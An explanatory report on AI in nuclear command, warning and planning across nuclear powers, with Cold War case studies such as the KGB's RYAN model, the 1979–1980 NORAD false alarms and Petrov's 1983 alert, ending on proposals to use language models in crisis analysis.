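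The Department of Energy wants its AI agents to record their design choices, which would help experts trace an error once they notice something odd. The record would help less if the error were in a result that the software had ranked as unimportant and nobody had opened. Experts could reduce the risk of missing such errors by reading a random sample of the low-ranked results, and by running the full simulation whenever a surrogate model's answer would decide whether a warhead passes.

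## What are the other nuclear powers doing?

American officials publish plans for AI in the weapons laboratories and answer questions from Congress about STRATCOM. Most of the other eight nuclear-armed states disclose much less. As of October 2025, Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had not stated a clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. But Russian specialists have written in some detail about automation in their country's nuclear forces.

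### Russia's Perimeter system

Perimeter is a backup system for launching Russia's nuclear missiles after an attack has killed the country's leaders or cut them off. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand. The Soviet Union put it into service in the mid-1980s. Its exact workings are secret, but most accounts describe roughly these steps:

1. Leaders switch the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Russian soil, such as flashes, radiation and shocks in the ground.
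3. If the sensors detect explosions, the system checks whether it can still reach the leadership.
4. If nobody answers, authority to launch passes to the officers who operate the system.
5. If those officers give the order, special rockets take off and broadcast it by radio to the surviving missiles.

Writers disagree about how much of this happens without people. RAND, an American research organisation, describes a system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders. Dmitry Stefanovich, a Moscow arms control researcher writing around 2019, says a human always remains in the chain. Both could be right, since the officers in step 4 are humans in the chain but not national leaders.

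An engineer could write Perimeter's conditions as a simple rule: if there have been explosions and the leadership does not answer, transfer authority. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the system as hard-coded and contrasts it with machine learning. A machine-learning model would also have needed training examples of nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union, and there were none.

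Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, mentions unconfirmed information that Perimeter's central component runs on AI software. This may reflect a broad definition of AI. Stefanovich quotes the official encyclopaedia of Russia's Strategic Missile Forces, which counts expert systems as military AI. These systems apply knowledge that specialists have written down, often as rules, so Perimeter could qualify as AI under that definition without using machine learning.

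General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was on duty. Viktor Yesin, a retired general, later said that Russia had improved it, according to the blog Russian Defense Policy. The improvements could have been new radios or new software, so although Perimeter is in service, any claim that it uses machine learning is speculation.

### AI in Russia's other nuclear work

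Russian sources describe several other uses in the nuclear forces, and most of them are proposals or conventional automation.

| Use | What the sources describe | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying mobile missile units | A 2015 article proposed automated management of supplies, including in wartime | Proposed |
| Predicting when missile parts will wear out | In 2018 researchers reported testing a neural network on air-conditioning equipment | Under test in 2018 |
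| Detecting missile attacks | Algorithms issue warnings and change the threat level automatically | In service, apparently with fixed rules |
| Judging an attack's size, source and purpose | Stefanovich describes this as a main objective for AI | Planned |
| Recognising targets and distributing warheads among them | Stefanovich calls targeting the most promising area for machine learning | Inferred |
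| Sending orders to missile units | A new generation of equipment arrived with the Yars mobile missile | In service, but not AI |

Some of this work, such as the air-conditioning test, was far removed from weapons. An air conditioner, unlike a missile's rocket motor, runs constantly and breaks often enough to supply plenty of examples of failure.

Stefanovich also wrote that "elements of AI" were already supporting decisions about managing the strategic nuclear forces, but he named no system. He worried most that officers might stay in the decision process but form their views entirely from a machine's conclusions, which he considered much more threatening than automating the launch itself.

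Operators have long had a small role in Russian missile warning. Ryabikhin explains that designers first planned to give operators of the early warning satellites a separate visual channel to judge a possible attack, but later removed it. They argued that highly qualified experts write the algorithm and others check it repeatedly, while an operator has less training and may be upset. Operators can still report through a separate channel that an automatic warning looks wrong.

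The designers' concern about stress was reasonable, but an algorithm covers only the situations its programmers thought of, and Ryabikhin admits that they cannot foresee every natural event or provocation. For some time, for example, the software did not handle the behaviour of the sun well. People also seem to have kept more influence than the design suggests. The European Leadership Network's survey *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* quotes an account of one missile launch in which radars and command posts detected the missile, but personnel analysed its flight and made the final decision on whether the warning was valid.

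Russian officials have spoken mostly about modernisation in general or about conventional forces. In 2020 President Vladimir Putin urged officials to keep upgrading nuclear command systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be", according to The Moscow Times (2020), though he was not necessarily referring to AI. Interfax's *RVSN introduces fourth generation combat management system* (2015) describes an earlier upgrade intended to transmit orders more reliably and over longer distances.

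In November 2026 Dmitry Shcherbinin, a Russian deputy defence minister, told the newspaper Kommersant that by September all six Russian force groups were using at least part of a digital system called Svod (Sotak, 2026, *ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства*). Svod shares battlefield information, including targets, among units at different levels. Shcherbinin said it was different from an automated command system. The same day, Sputnik's *俄国防部：用于战场决策的人工智能正引入俄武装力量并接受实战检验* (2026) reported him as saying that the armed forces were introducing AI to help with battlefield decisions and had begun testing some of it in combat.

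These systems are conventional and are either in service or being tested. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology, expects Russia's nuclear forces to become part of the wider effort, with human operators analysing the results alongside the software. According to Fox News, he thinks Perimeter's survival implies that Russia prefers semi-automatic systems to fully automatic ones.

The missile forces are also buying drones. TASS's *Russia's Strategic Missile Forces to be equipped with modern UAVs* reports that Karakayev said in December 2025 that the forces' drone fleet had more than doubled in a year and that future drones would carry out reconnaissance and strikes. Drones with image recognition could help guard mobile launchers in a forest, but this is an inference.

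### China

China is building much of its missile warning system now, decades after the United States and the Soviet Union built theirs. Su and colleagues describe a growing network of satellites, over-the-horizon radars, and radars for detecting stealth aircraft or low-flying cruise missiles. They write that AI has "not yet been directly associated" with these efforts. Its use in Chinese nuclear warning is therefore an inference, though a plausible one, because machine learning is well suited to combining data from many kinds of sensor.

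Analysts think the data goes to regional joint command posts. If so, AI that China buys for conventional operations could influence nuclear warning without anyone labelling it nuclear, as Maven could in the United States.

The time for a decision may also be shrinking. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but US officials say it may be moving towards launching on warning, citing its many new missile silos. Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's missile force, claimed in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. A former officer has reasons to make his country's deterrent sound quick, so his claim is weak evidence of actual procedure.

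Chinese military writers use the term "intelligentised warfare" for a future in which AI helps run operations at every level. Chinese specialists have also warned about AI in nuclear forces. Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar of cyber policy, wrote in 2025 that opaque AI in facilities such as nuclear control systems would complicate decisions and make people doubt the system in an emergency. Others fear that AI will speed up escalation or weaken deterrence. These are scholars' opinions, and they are not evidence of which AI systems the missile force has installed.

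Chinese researchers also worry about American AI. In 2018 two scholars at Tsinghua University wrote that China and Russia increasingly feared technology for tracking mobile launchers. China has its own imaging satellites and could train detectors to search for American bombers or missile submarines in port. The pages of Chinese research that Su and colleagues cite are more about the risks of such technology than about Chinese programmes, so this use is also inferred.

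Submarine detection may matter more to the United States, which keeps a large part of its nuclear force at sea. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore warned that AI, better sensors and autonomous vehicles could expose American submarines, and argued for adding mobile land-based missiles. On the ChinaTalk podcast, in *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials disagreed about the danger. Pranay Vaddi did not think the oceans were close to becoming transparent enough to reveal submarines. Chris McGuire thought the United States could not count on hiding such large vessels even for the next five to ten years, because AI can pick out a much weaker signal from the noise. Neither cited a Chinese system that can detect submarines this way.

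China's published nuclear research includes a use of AI that could help arms control. In 2025 researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy described a neural network for telling real warheads from decoys. They trained it on simulated radiation measurements, and designed the inspection so that the inspector would learn whether an object was a warhead but not how it worked. The system is still research, and the network would need testing on real warheads, which a government would be reluctant to lend.

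China has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1996, so its warhead designers at the China Academy of Engineering Physics have the same reason as their American counterparts to train fast surrogates for physics simulations. Outsiders can only infer whether they rely on these surrogates to assess warheads.

### Britain and France

Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, while France also has nuclear-armed aircraft. Both governments have said since 2022 that people will keep control of nuclear decisions. Britain's Ministry of Defence warned that year that AI could "disrupt strategic paradigms", including through "machine-speed escalation". In 2023 a House of Lords committee said that AI might threaten retaliatory forces and make an adversary more likely to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis.

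A January 2025 opinion on military AI from France's defence ethics committee calls for clear chains of responsibility for command, control and execution, whatever functions the AI performs. The opinion covers the armed forces in general. In nuclear planning, it would apply most directly if a model prepared a targeting option, because an officer would have to answer for that option and could not blame the software.

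Britain's Defence AI Centre and France's AMIAD, which the French defence ministry set up in 2024, are central organisations for military AI that serve all of their countries' armed forces. Software they share across the forces could be used in nuclear planning or submarine maintenance, but this is an inference.

The same applies to the laboratories. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment and the military division of France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, have maintained warheads without nuclear tests since the 1990s. They depend on simulations, and surrogate models would suit that work.

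Britain has a simple answer to the problem that Perimeter addresses. Each new prime minister writes letters of instruction to the commanders of the missile submarines, who would open them if an attack destroyed the government. People would then carry out the instructions. This works because a submarine can hide for weeks, which gives its commander time to establish that the government has been destroyed.

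### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

India's best-documented use of AI near a nuclear force is in the BrahMos cruise missile. India fired BrahMos missiles with conventional warheads during its May 2025 conflict with Pakistan, and a Pakistani research institute cited by Su and colleagues says they had AI-based guidance and target recognition. One strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

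Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to speed up its response with AI. But faster software would not answer the adviser's question, because radar can't show what kind of warhead a BrahMos carries, even if a program might identify the missile within a second. Pakistan could gain more by ensuring that its forces and commanders could survive a first explosion and wait before responding.

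Indian officials have said little about AI in nuclear forces, although retired officers and academics discuss it. India has reportedly negotiated to buy long-range warning radars from Russia. India's political council, the only body that can authorise nuclear use, receives its information from a separate executive council, which could use AI to prepare it. Both this possibility and any use of AI in Pakistani nuclear warning are inferences. Pakistan has endorsed a 2024 international document that calls for human control over nuclear decisions.

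Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and its use of AI for targeting in conventional war has attracted much more attention. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) cites reports that the Lavender target identification system had a high error rate and that operators lacked time to check its recommendations. These reports show how human review can fail under pressure, but they aren't evidence that Israel uses AI in its nuclear forces.

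Under North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers their command system. The law does not specify whether a machine would launch the strike or officers would follow standing orders. Written instructions to a missile commander, similar to the letters Britain gives its submarine commanders, would satisfy the wording. Su and colleagues found no clear official position from Israel or North Korea on AI and nuclear weapons, so claims about AI in either country's nuclear planning, warning or warhead maintenance are guesses.

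### Why a vulnerable state might automate more

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a country afraid of losing its leaders in a first strike may automate its command system so that it can still retaliate. The benefit depends on how vulnerable the country already is. Suppose two states each expect 100 attacks on their leadership in 100,000 years. Each could install a system that makes retaliation more likely but would launch by mistake ten times in that time.

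| State | Chance of retaliating without the system | Chance with it | Failures to retaliate prevented | Mistaken launches added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden submarines and reliable backup orders | 95% | 99% | 4 | 10 |
| Exposed leaders and missiles | 40% | 90% | 50 | 10 |

In the first state, the system would cause more mistaken launches than it would prevent failures to retaliate. The second state might think the system worthwhile, especially if certain retaliation also made an attack less likely. But a mistaken launch starts a nuclear war, whereas a failure to retaliate comes after one has begun. If the second state considers a mistaken launch more than five times as bad as a failure to retaliate, it should also reject the system, unless the added deterrence outweighs the remaining harm.

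The same fear could lead a government to accept faster analysis while keeping people in charge of launch decisions. It might let software rank threats without a second analyst checking the ranking, or merge sensor reports before anyone has compared them. Russia has recent reasons for this fear. Ukrainian drones, some with AI guidance, damaged Russian early warning radars and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) notes that Russian writers were already worried that AI-enabled drones could attack nuclear forces or their command posts.

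McGuire offers a different explanation for Perimeter. He thinks Russia automated because its leaders did not trust their people to carry out a launch order, and that the United States has less need to do so because its crews are more professional. A state that puts more missiles on hidden submarines should lose interest in automation if vulnerability is the main cause, but it may automate anyway if the main cause is distrust. Perimeter fits both explanations, so it can't show which is right.

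A frightened government could make its missiles harder to destroy or give officers advance instructions instead of automating the launch order. Automation does not protect the missiles, and Yesin pointed out that Perimeter could launch only those that survived a first strike. Political leaders may also dislike giving control to a machine, particularly in countries where they already keep it from their generals.

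An aggressive state might also automate nuclear launch to make its threats more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed more than 100 British members of Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia. They randomly varied whether a person or an automatic system would carry out Russia's threat to use nuclear weapons against an intervention. Automation made the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat and the politicians nine points more likely to support backing down.

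However, the politicians did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable. They may have backed down because they were less certain about a machine, or because nobody can bargain with it. The survey also told people that the automated system existed, whereas a real government would have to convince its rival of this, probably without revealing the software. The experiment is therefore better evidence that automation could frighten people than that a state could benefit from threatening to use it.

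### Are newer systems easier to automate?

A country that builds a warning network today can choose digital sensors, common data formats and enough computing power for machine learning from the start. The United States has to connect new software to a mix of certified systems, some of them decades old, without interrupting their operation. This suggests that China could adopt AI in its warning network more easily than the United States, as could India if it builds a new network around imported radars.

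The American military has recorded missile launches with infrared satellites for more than half a century, and engineers can train and test models on those recordings. A country with a new sensor network has fewer recordings, and its crews have had less time to learn which alarms are false. Imported equipment may also come with algorithms that the buyer can't inspect.

In 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system falsely reported five American missiles. Messmer writes that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the alarm partly because the system was new. An operator of a new AI system might be just as suspicious, or might assume that a modern system has overcome the old problems. Ease of installation is therefore little evidence that a country can use AI safely.

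Older nuclear powers can also replace parts of their systems. Russia has introduced new radars and satellites since its Soviet-era network decayed in the 1990s. *Когнитивные региональные системы контроля воздушного пространства* (2025), by Khomyakov, Logvinov and colleagues at a Russian design bureau, proposes adding AI to regional airspace surveillance. The proposed system resembles NORAD's Pathfinder more than a system for detecting ballistic missiles, but the proposal shows that Russian engineers are considering AI for new sensor networks.

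### How a rival's AI drives adoption

A government seldom knows what software its rival uses, so it has to act on an estimate. Suppose it estimates that rushing to adopt an AI warning tool would cause 3 units of expected harm from accidents. Going without the tool would cause 10 units of harm if the rival has one and none if it doesn't. The government should adopt the tool if it thinks the chance that the rival has one is above 30%, because at 30% the expected harm of going without it is also 3 units (0.3 × 10).

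A government may adopt AI for its nuclear forces because it suspects a rival has done so, even if the rival has not and cannot prove it. The rival may then respond by adopting AI as well, and each government can cite the other's programme as proof that it was right to hurry. Saltini (2023) warns in *AI and Nuclear Command, Control and Communications* that this fear of falling behind could push the five oldest nuclear powers into a race to add AI to their nuclear command systems.

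Public arguments for conventional military AI already follow this pattern. Sputnik's *Russian Military’s AI Integration Work Is Tit-for-Tat Response to NATO’s Experiments* (2026) presents a new Russian centre for training drone AI as a response to Western systems in Ukraine. Sputnik is Russian state media with an interest in blaming NATO, so the article is better evidence of how Russia justifies its programme than of why it began. American officials likewise cite Chinese competition when they argue for faster adoption.

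Fear of a rival's AI can also lead a country to add missiles rather than AI. In the Livermore report, the response to better submarine detection was a mobile missile. This might make a country feel safer without giving software a larger role in its decisions, but its rival would then have more launchers to search for and a new reason to improve its detectors.

There is good reason to doubt that a race in nuclear AI is inevitable. The United States has known about Perimeter since the 1990s and has not built a copy, although a few American strategists have argued for one. McGuire notes that Moscow did not build Perimeter to close a "dead hand gap" either. Riddle's *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army* describes Russia as following the American and Chinese lead on military AI, but conservatively. A government that adopts an AI warning tool because a rival has one makes itself less safe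 if the tool produces more false alarms than the old system.

Nuclear powers could compete more over AI for analysis than over AI for launch systems. A leader can easily explain why a machine should not start a nuclear war, and Scharre and Depp see modest progress towards agreement on that point, including China's 2024 statement with the United States. It is harder to explain to a general why a rival's analysts should be allowed to have faster software, especially when the general may be unable to find out how good that software is.

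## Did nuclear planners rely too much on computers before AI?

In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, struggled to judge how quickly American power was growing. It reportedly told Soviet leaders that it could no longer assess the balance between the two sides without a computer model. The programme that followed was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". RYAN is one of four Cold War cases, none involving machine learning, that show how people used, and sometimes resisted, computer assessments of nuclear danger. The others are the American war plan, the US false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and a Soviet false alarm in 1983.

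### A score for the balance of power

Much of the public information about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed American and British officials. The US government declassified the review in 2015.

According to the review, the KGB began running the model in 1979. Military and economic specialists built it from 40,000 weighted pieces of data, reportedly covering the factors the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new figures. The model fixed the combined military, economic and political power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union on the same scale.

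| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A comfortable margin |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result in 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would warn leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

Because the American score was fixed, the Soviet score could fall even when nothing had changed in the Soviet Union. If the Soviet score was 50 and American power grew by 10%, the Soviet score would drop to about 45.

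The bigger problem was that analysts read the score on the assumption that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead. The score only compared the two countries' strength and gave no evidence about American intentions. An economist could have concluded from the same decline that the Soviet economy was in trouble, which was true.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board suspected that a numerical answer appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. The KGB reportedly sent results to the Politburo, the top leadership committee, every month. The board's review also includes a claim, from a redacted source, that the Soviet Union would attack within weeks if the score fell below 40. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo had based any plans on the model, and could not tell how much it influenced the leaders' thinking.

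### Reporting what Moscow wanted to hear

RYAN also involved a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing to attack. In February 1983 KGB headquarters told its offices in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. Soviet intelligence wanted to know about the president's airborne command post and the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings. The London office later had to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses.

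A government expecting a nuclear war might well stockpile blood, but hospitals also hold blood drives in peacetime. The list of indicators eventually grew to 292, according to Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). If each had a 5% chance of appearing for harmless reasons in a given fortnight, an office would have about 15 to report each fortnight.

The KGB saw part of this problem. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records that in August 1984 a KGB general warned East German colleagues not to let a large number of indicators deceive them. The general also saw the opposite danger, that the West could attack without making all the preparations on the list, because about a third of its nuclear forces were always at high readiness.

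None of the London officers who worked mainly on RYAN believed an attack was imminent, and two told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They sent in the reports anyway. In March 1984 the office cabled Moscow a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise, describing it as "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC. The office also reported a local campaign for blood donors, and headquarters praised the report as especially interesting.

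These officers could recognise an ordinary blood drive, which the computer could not. But their reports seldom gave specific sources or context, so their doubts did not reach Moscow. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes a cycle in which worried leaders demanded more reports, which then worried them further. The fault was human, because the officers found it easier to supply the reports than to challenge the request.

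### How close did RYAN bring the world to war?

In an exercise called Able Archer 83, held from 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO practised its procedures for using nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert and moved some nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. Leonard Perroots, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe, saw signs of the alert and advised against raising American readiness. The board judged that the officers in charge had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

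The board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", though it found the depth of Soviet concern hard to judge. The National Security Archive, a research group that spent 12 years getting the board's review released, calls it the strongest evidence yet that the danger was real.

Miles disagrees, citing archives from former Soviet allies that show RYAN was still a research project in November 1983. A month earlier, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence had told the East Germans that the "central and fundamental decisions" about it were still to come. The KGB set up a dedicated RYAN division only in July 1984, according to Wolf, and the catalogue of indicators published by the Wilson Center Digital Archive dates from that November. Miles also found that most accounts of a near-war rely on one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London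 who was spying for Britain.

Some Soviet-bloc officials distrusted RYAN. Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, later called it a "burdensome waste of time". A senior Communist Party official in Moscow noted that American computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and thought people should be just as suspicious of a Soviet system.

The two accounts may partly describe different things, since the KGB could have been sending the Politburo a monthly power score while its system for detecting an attack was unfinished. Miles has the better evidence on whether RYAN nearly caused a war because it comes from the Soviet side, although the KGB's own archives remain largely closed. The evidence that RYAN distorted intelligence reporting is much stronger than the evidence that its results nearly started a war.

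American analysts made the opposite mistake without a computer model. In two 1984 intelligence estimates, they stated confidently that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war. The board criticised them for explaining away facts that didn't fit and for not warning readers about the risks if the estimates were wrong.

### Required damage and the American war plan

American planners also put great trust in numbers. The damage expectancy they calculated had to reach a required level, and a small increase in that level could add many weapons. If each weapon independently has a 70% chance of destroying its target, two weapons give a 91% chance and three give about 97%, so raising the requirement from 90% to 95% would add a third weapon for every such target.

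| Required probability | Weapons per target | Weapons for 100 targets | Targets destroyed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 100 | 70 |
| 90% | 2 | 200 | 91 |
| 95% | 3 | 300 | 97 |
| 99% | 4 | 400 | 99 |

Raising the requirement from 90% to 99% doubles the number of weapons but destroys only about eight more targets. Whether those eight are worth another 200 nuclear weapons is a political and moral question. A planner who is ordered to meet the percentage has little reason to ask that question.

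General Lee Butler did question the war plan. In 1991 he took charge of Strategic Air Command, which then controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, and the next year he became STRATCOM's first commander. He reviewed the plan's more than 10,000 targets one by one and removed thousands of them. He later called the plan the most absurd and irresponsible document he had ever reviewed, with the possible exception of the Soviet one.

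The planning software could calculate how to destroy a bridge with 90% probability, but a person had to ask whether the bridge still mattered. People had also caused the excess. They had drawn up the target list and set the required damage, and for decades few civilian officials had looked closely at how planners turned the president's guidance into targets. Butler's review came as the Cold War was ending, which made cuts much easier, so it is weak evidence that a careful reviewer could have shrunk the plan ten years earlier.

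### Why the calculations left out fire

Another flaw in the damage calculations was that, for more than half a century, US war planners counted blast damage but not fire damage. No amount of computing power would have fixed this. A nuclear explosion gives off enough heat to start fires across a wide area, and these can merge into a single mass fire, as they did at Hiroshima.

In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden examines why planners left fire out of their calculations. During the Second World War, American air force officers had concentrated on destroying particular buildings with high explosives. After the war their organisations paid for research into how blast damages buildings, and engineers turned the results into numbers that planners could use. Planners had no such numbers for fire and came to regard it as too unpredictable to include. Eden argues that this reasoning was partly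 circular, since fire seemed unpredictable largely because nobody had studied it as thoroughly as blast.

Eden cites physicists who found that mass fires from modern weapons would often destroy a much larger area than the blast, and that planners could predict this. If fire destroyed buildings out to twice the distance that the blast did, it would cover four times the area. Planners who ignored fire could assign several weapons to a group of factories when one would be enough, and would greatly underestimate civilian deaths. The omission mattered much less for missile silos, since fire does little to a buried concrete structure.

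In the planners' defense, rain or low cloud may weaken a fire, so someone who must guarantee a certain amount of damage should not count on it. Leaving fire out is reasonable when estimating the minimum damage to a factory, but it is a bad way to estimate for a president how many people would die.

The physicists found the omission by studying how cities burn. Checking the computer results against one another could not have revealed it, because the blast calculations were consistent. Eden's account is mostly about organisations, but the computers probably made the omission harder to notice by producing a precise answer that left out fire damage.

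### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

People in the American warning centres were better at catching the machines' mistakes. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, counted about 3,850 conferences among duty officers in 18 months, or about seven a day. Most were routine and concerned ambiguous sensor readings or changes to the sensors. Four times, a possible threat was serious enough to bring in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

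| Date | Cause |
|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A radar mistook part of an old rocket, about to fall from orbit, for a missile launch |
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack data entered NORAD's live computers |
| 15 March 1980 | The Soviet Union fired four missiles in training, and one produced an unusual forecast of the threatened area |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip inserted false missile numbers into NORAD's messages |

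The false warning of November 1979 came from test software that simulated a Soviet missile attack, according to the National Security Archive, which corrects newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes how false warnings in this period set off alerts among US bomber and missile forces. Soviet leaders complained to Washington of "extreme danger", and the US defense secretary told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would contain them.

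The alarm of June 1980 began with a message that NORAD sent continuously to the other command posts to check that the communication lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s.

At 2:26 a.m., the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers called NORAD, where the staff could see no launches, but SAC's duty controller still sent crews to their bombers to start the engines. SAC's display cleared and then showed missiles launched from land. Then the Pentagon's display showed an attack from submarines.

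Within minutes, the officers concluded that the warnings were false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts' displays showed different attacks. NORAD's staff couldn't see the messages that their own computers were sending. Three days later they ran the equipment in the same configuration to reproduce the error, and bomber crews started their engines again. The chip cost 46 cents, according to later GAO testimony, and fixing the chip, the test procedures and the facilities cost more than $16 million.

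People had made the false alarm more dangerous by choosing to test the lines with a message that looked like an attack warning, and by telling the duty officer to alert the crews at any sign of missiles. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because the procedure was already under way. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) also attributed the system's wider shortcomings to poor management and unsuitable computers.

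Hart and Goldwater found that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war, since only senior leaders could have ordered an attack. GAO later testified that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, because sending crews to their bombers is a much smaller step than sending the bombers to attack. But even that smaller step could have alarmed Soviet observers, especially in a crisis.

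The senators also worried that the officers might not have recognised a real attack if it had followed a burst of meaningless data. The officers had dismissed the warnings partly because the data made no sense.

### Would an AI have believed the 1979 attack?

Lin argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 simulation for a real attack. A realistic simulation produces the same readings as an attack, so telling them apart requires information from outside the sensor data.

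Whether an AI would have caught the mistake depends on where the false data entered. An AI that read only NORAD's displays could not have detected it. One that also received data directly from the satellites and radars could have noticed that they showed no missiles. Lin's argument is strongest if the simulation replaces the direct data too. In that case, an officer could still telephone a radar station or ask whether anyone was running a test. Engineers could give an AI the test schedule, but this would not have helped if nobody had scheduled the simulation to appear on the live system.

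The 1980 alarm would have been easier for a machine to catch. A program with fixed rules could have compared each outgoing message with the data that went into it, and NORAD later added such a program.

### Stanislav Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported the launch of one US missile and then four more, and rated the alert as highly reliable. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, suspected an error, as The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* recounts. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

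Petrov said in later interviews that he had expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, because five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also distrusted the new system and knew that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The software could compare a bright spot with the heat of a rocket, but it could not judge whether a five-missile attack was plausible.

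According to The Conversation, he did not tell his superiors about the alert. In most other accounts, including his own, he reported it to them as a false alarm. He had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might have rejected the warning even if he had reported it as real. It is therefore impossible to know whether he prevented a war.

Petrov's reasoning could also have failed. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, Soviet leaders feared a sudden strike on Moscow by a new American missile, the Pershing II, which they thought would arrive about eight minutes after detection. An attack meant to kill the leadership might use only a few missiles. Petrov admitted that he had never been certain. He told the BBC in 2013 that he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education, and he thought his colleagues would have reported an attack. If he was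 right, the outcome depended partly on who was working that night.

### What carries over to machine learning?

A machine learning model can inherit a gap like the missing fire damage. If engineers trained one on decades of damage estimates that counted only blast, it would learn to predict only blast damage. It could match the old estimates almost perfectly, so testing it against more of them would not reveal the problem. To detect it, engineers would need evidence from burnt cities or from experiments with fire.

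RYAN's reporting problem could also return if a language model summarised the reports. If ten offices working from one list of indicators all reported blood drives, the model could treat their agreement as strong evidence of war preparations. To avoid this mistake, the model would need information showing that every office had been told to look for blood drives. But a language model with access to British newspapers could have detected that a "strategic" cable repeated a published story, which the KGB's old computer model could not have done.

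A learned model may be harder to repair than these earlier systems. NORAD's engineers traced the 1980 alarm to one chip and could replace it. Soviet analysts could, in principle, have argued about the weight their model gave to currency reserves. A neural network that mistakes a test for an attack has no single faulty part to replace. Engineers can retrain it on that example, but they then have to check whether retraining has caused new mistakes.

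The errors may also be harder to spot. Random 2s made the displays show an attack that changed from one screen to the next, so the officers soon saw that it was nonsense. A program that combined all the data before sending it out could show every command post the same false attack, and a language model could add a convincing explanation for it.

Language models have one advantage over the warning software of 1983 because they are trained on a great deal of text about war and politics. Given the same warning, a model might well produce Petrov's objection that five missiles would be a strange way to begin a nuclear war. But its training text probably also includes accounts of Petrov, so a correct answer about his case would be weak evidence that it could recognise a new kind of false alarm.

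## How well do language models reason about nuclear crises?

Stanislav Petrov had to judge whether the United States would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Robert Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use language models to help with such questions. In published tests, how often models chose to use nuclear weapons depended heavily on the model, the rules of the exercise and the wording of the question. None of the tests could show whether a model's judgement was right, because there has never been a nuclear exchange to compare it with.

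### What would the models do?

The main proposals cover four kinds of work, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Use | Example | How someone could check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising intelligence | Reducing 200 reports on a missile base to one page | Compare the page with the reports |
| Drafting options | Listing ways to respond to a blockade | Ask planners whether each option is feasible and what is missing |
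| Playing the opposing side | Choosing an adversary's moves in an exercise | Ask specialists on that country whether the moves are plausible |
| Predicting responses | Estimating the chance that a strike leads to nuclear retaliation | Wait and see what the adversary does |

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes proposals to use language models for tasks ranging from evaluating intelligence to generating courses of action. Companies were already marketing software for some of this work in 2024. One example in the paper is Donovan, a Scale AI chatbot that customers can adapt to classified data.

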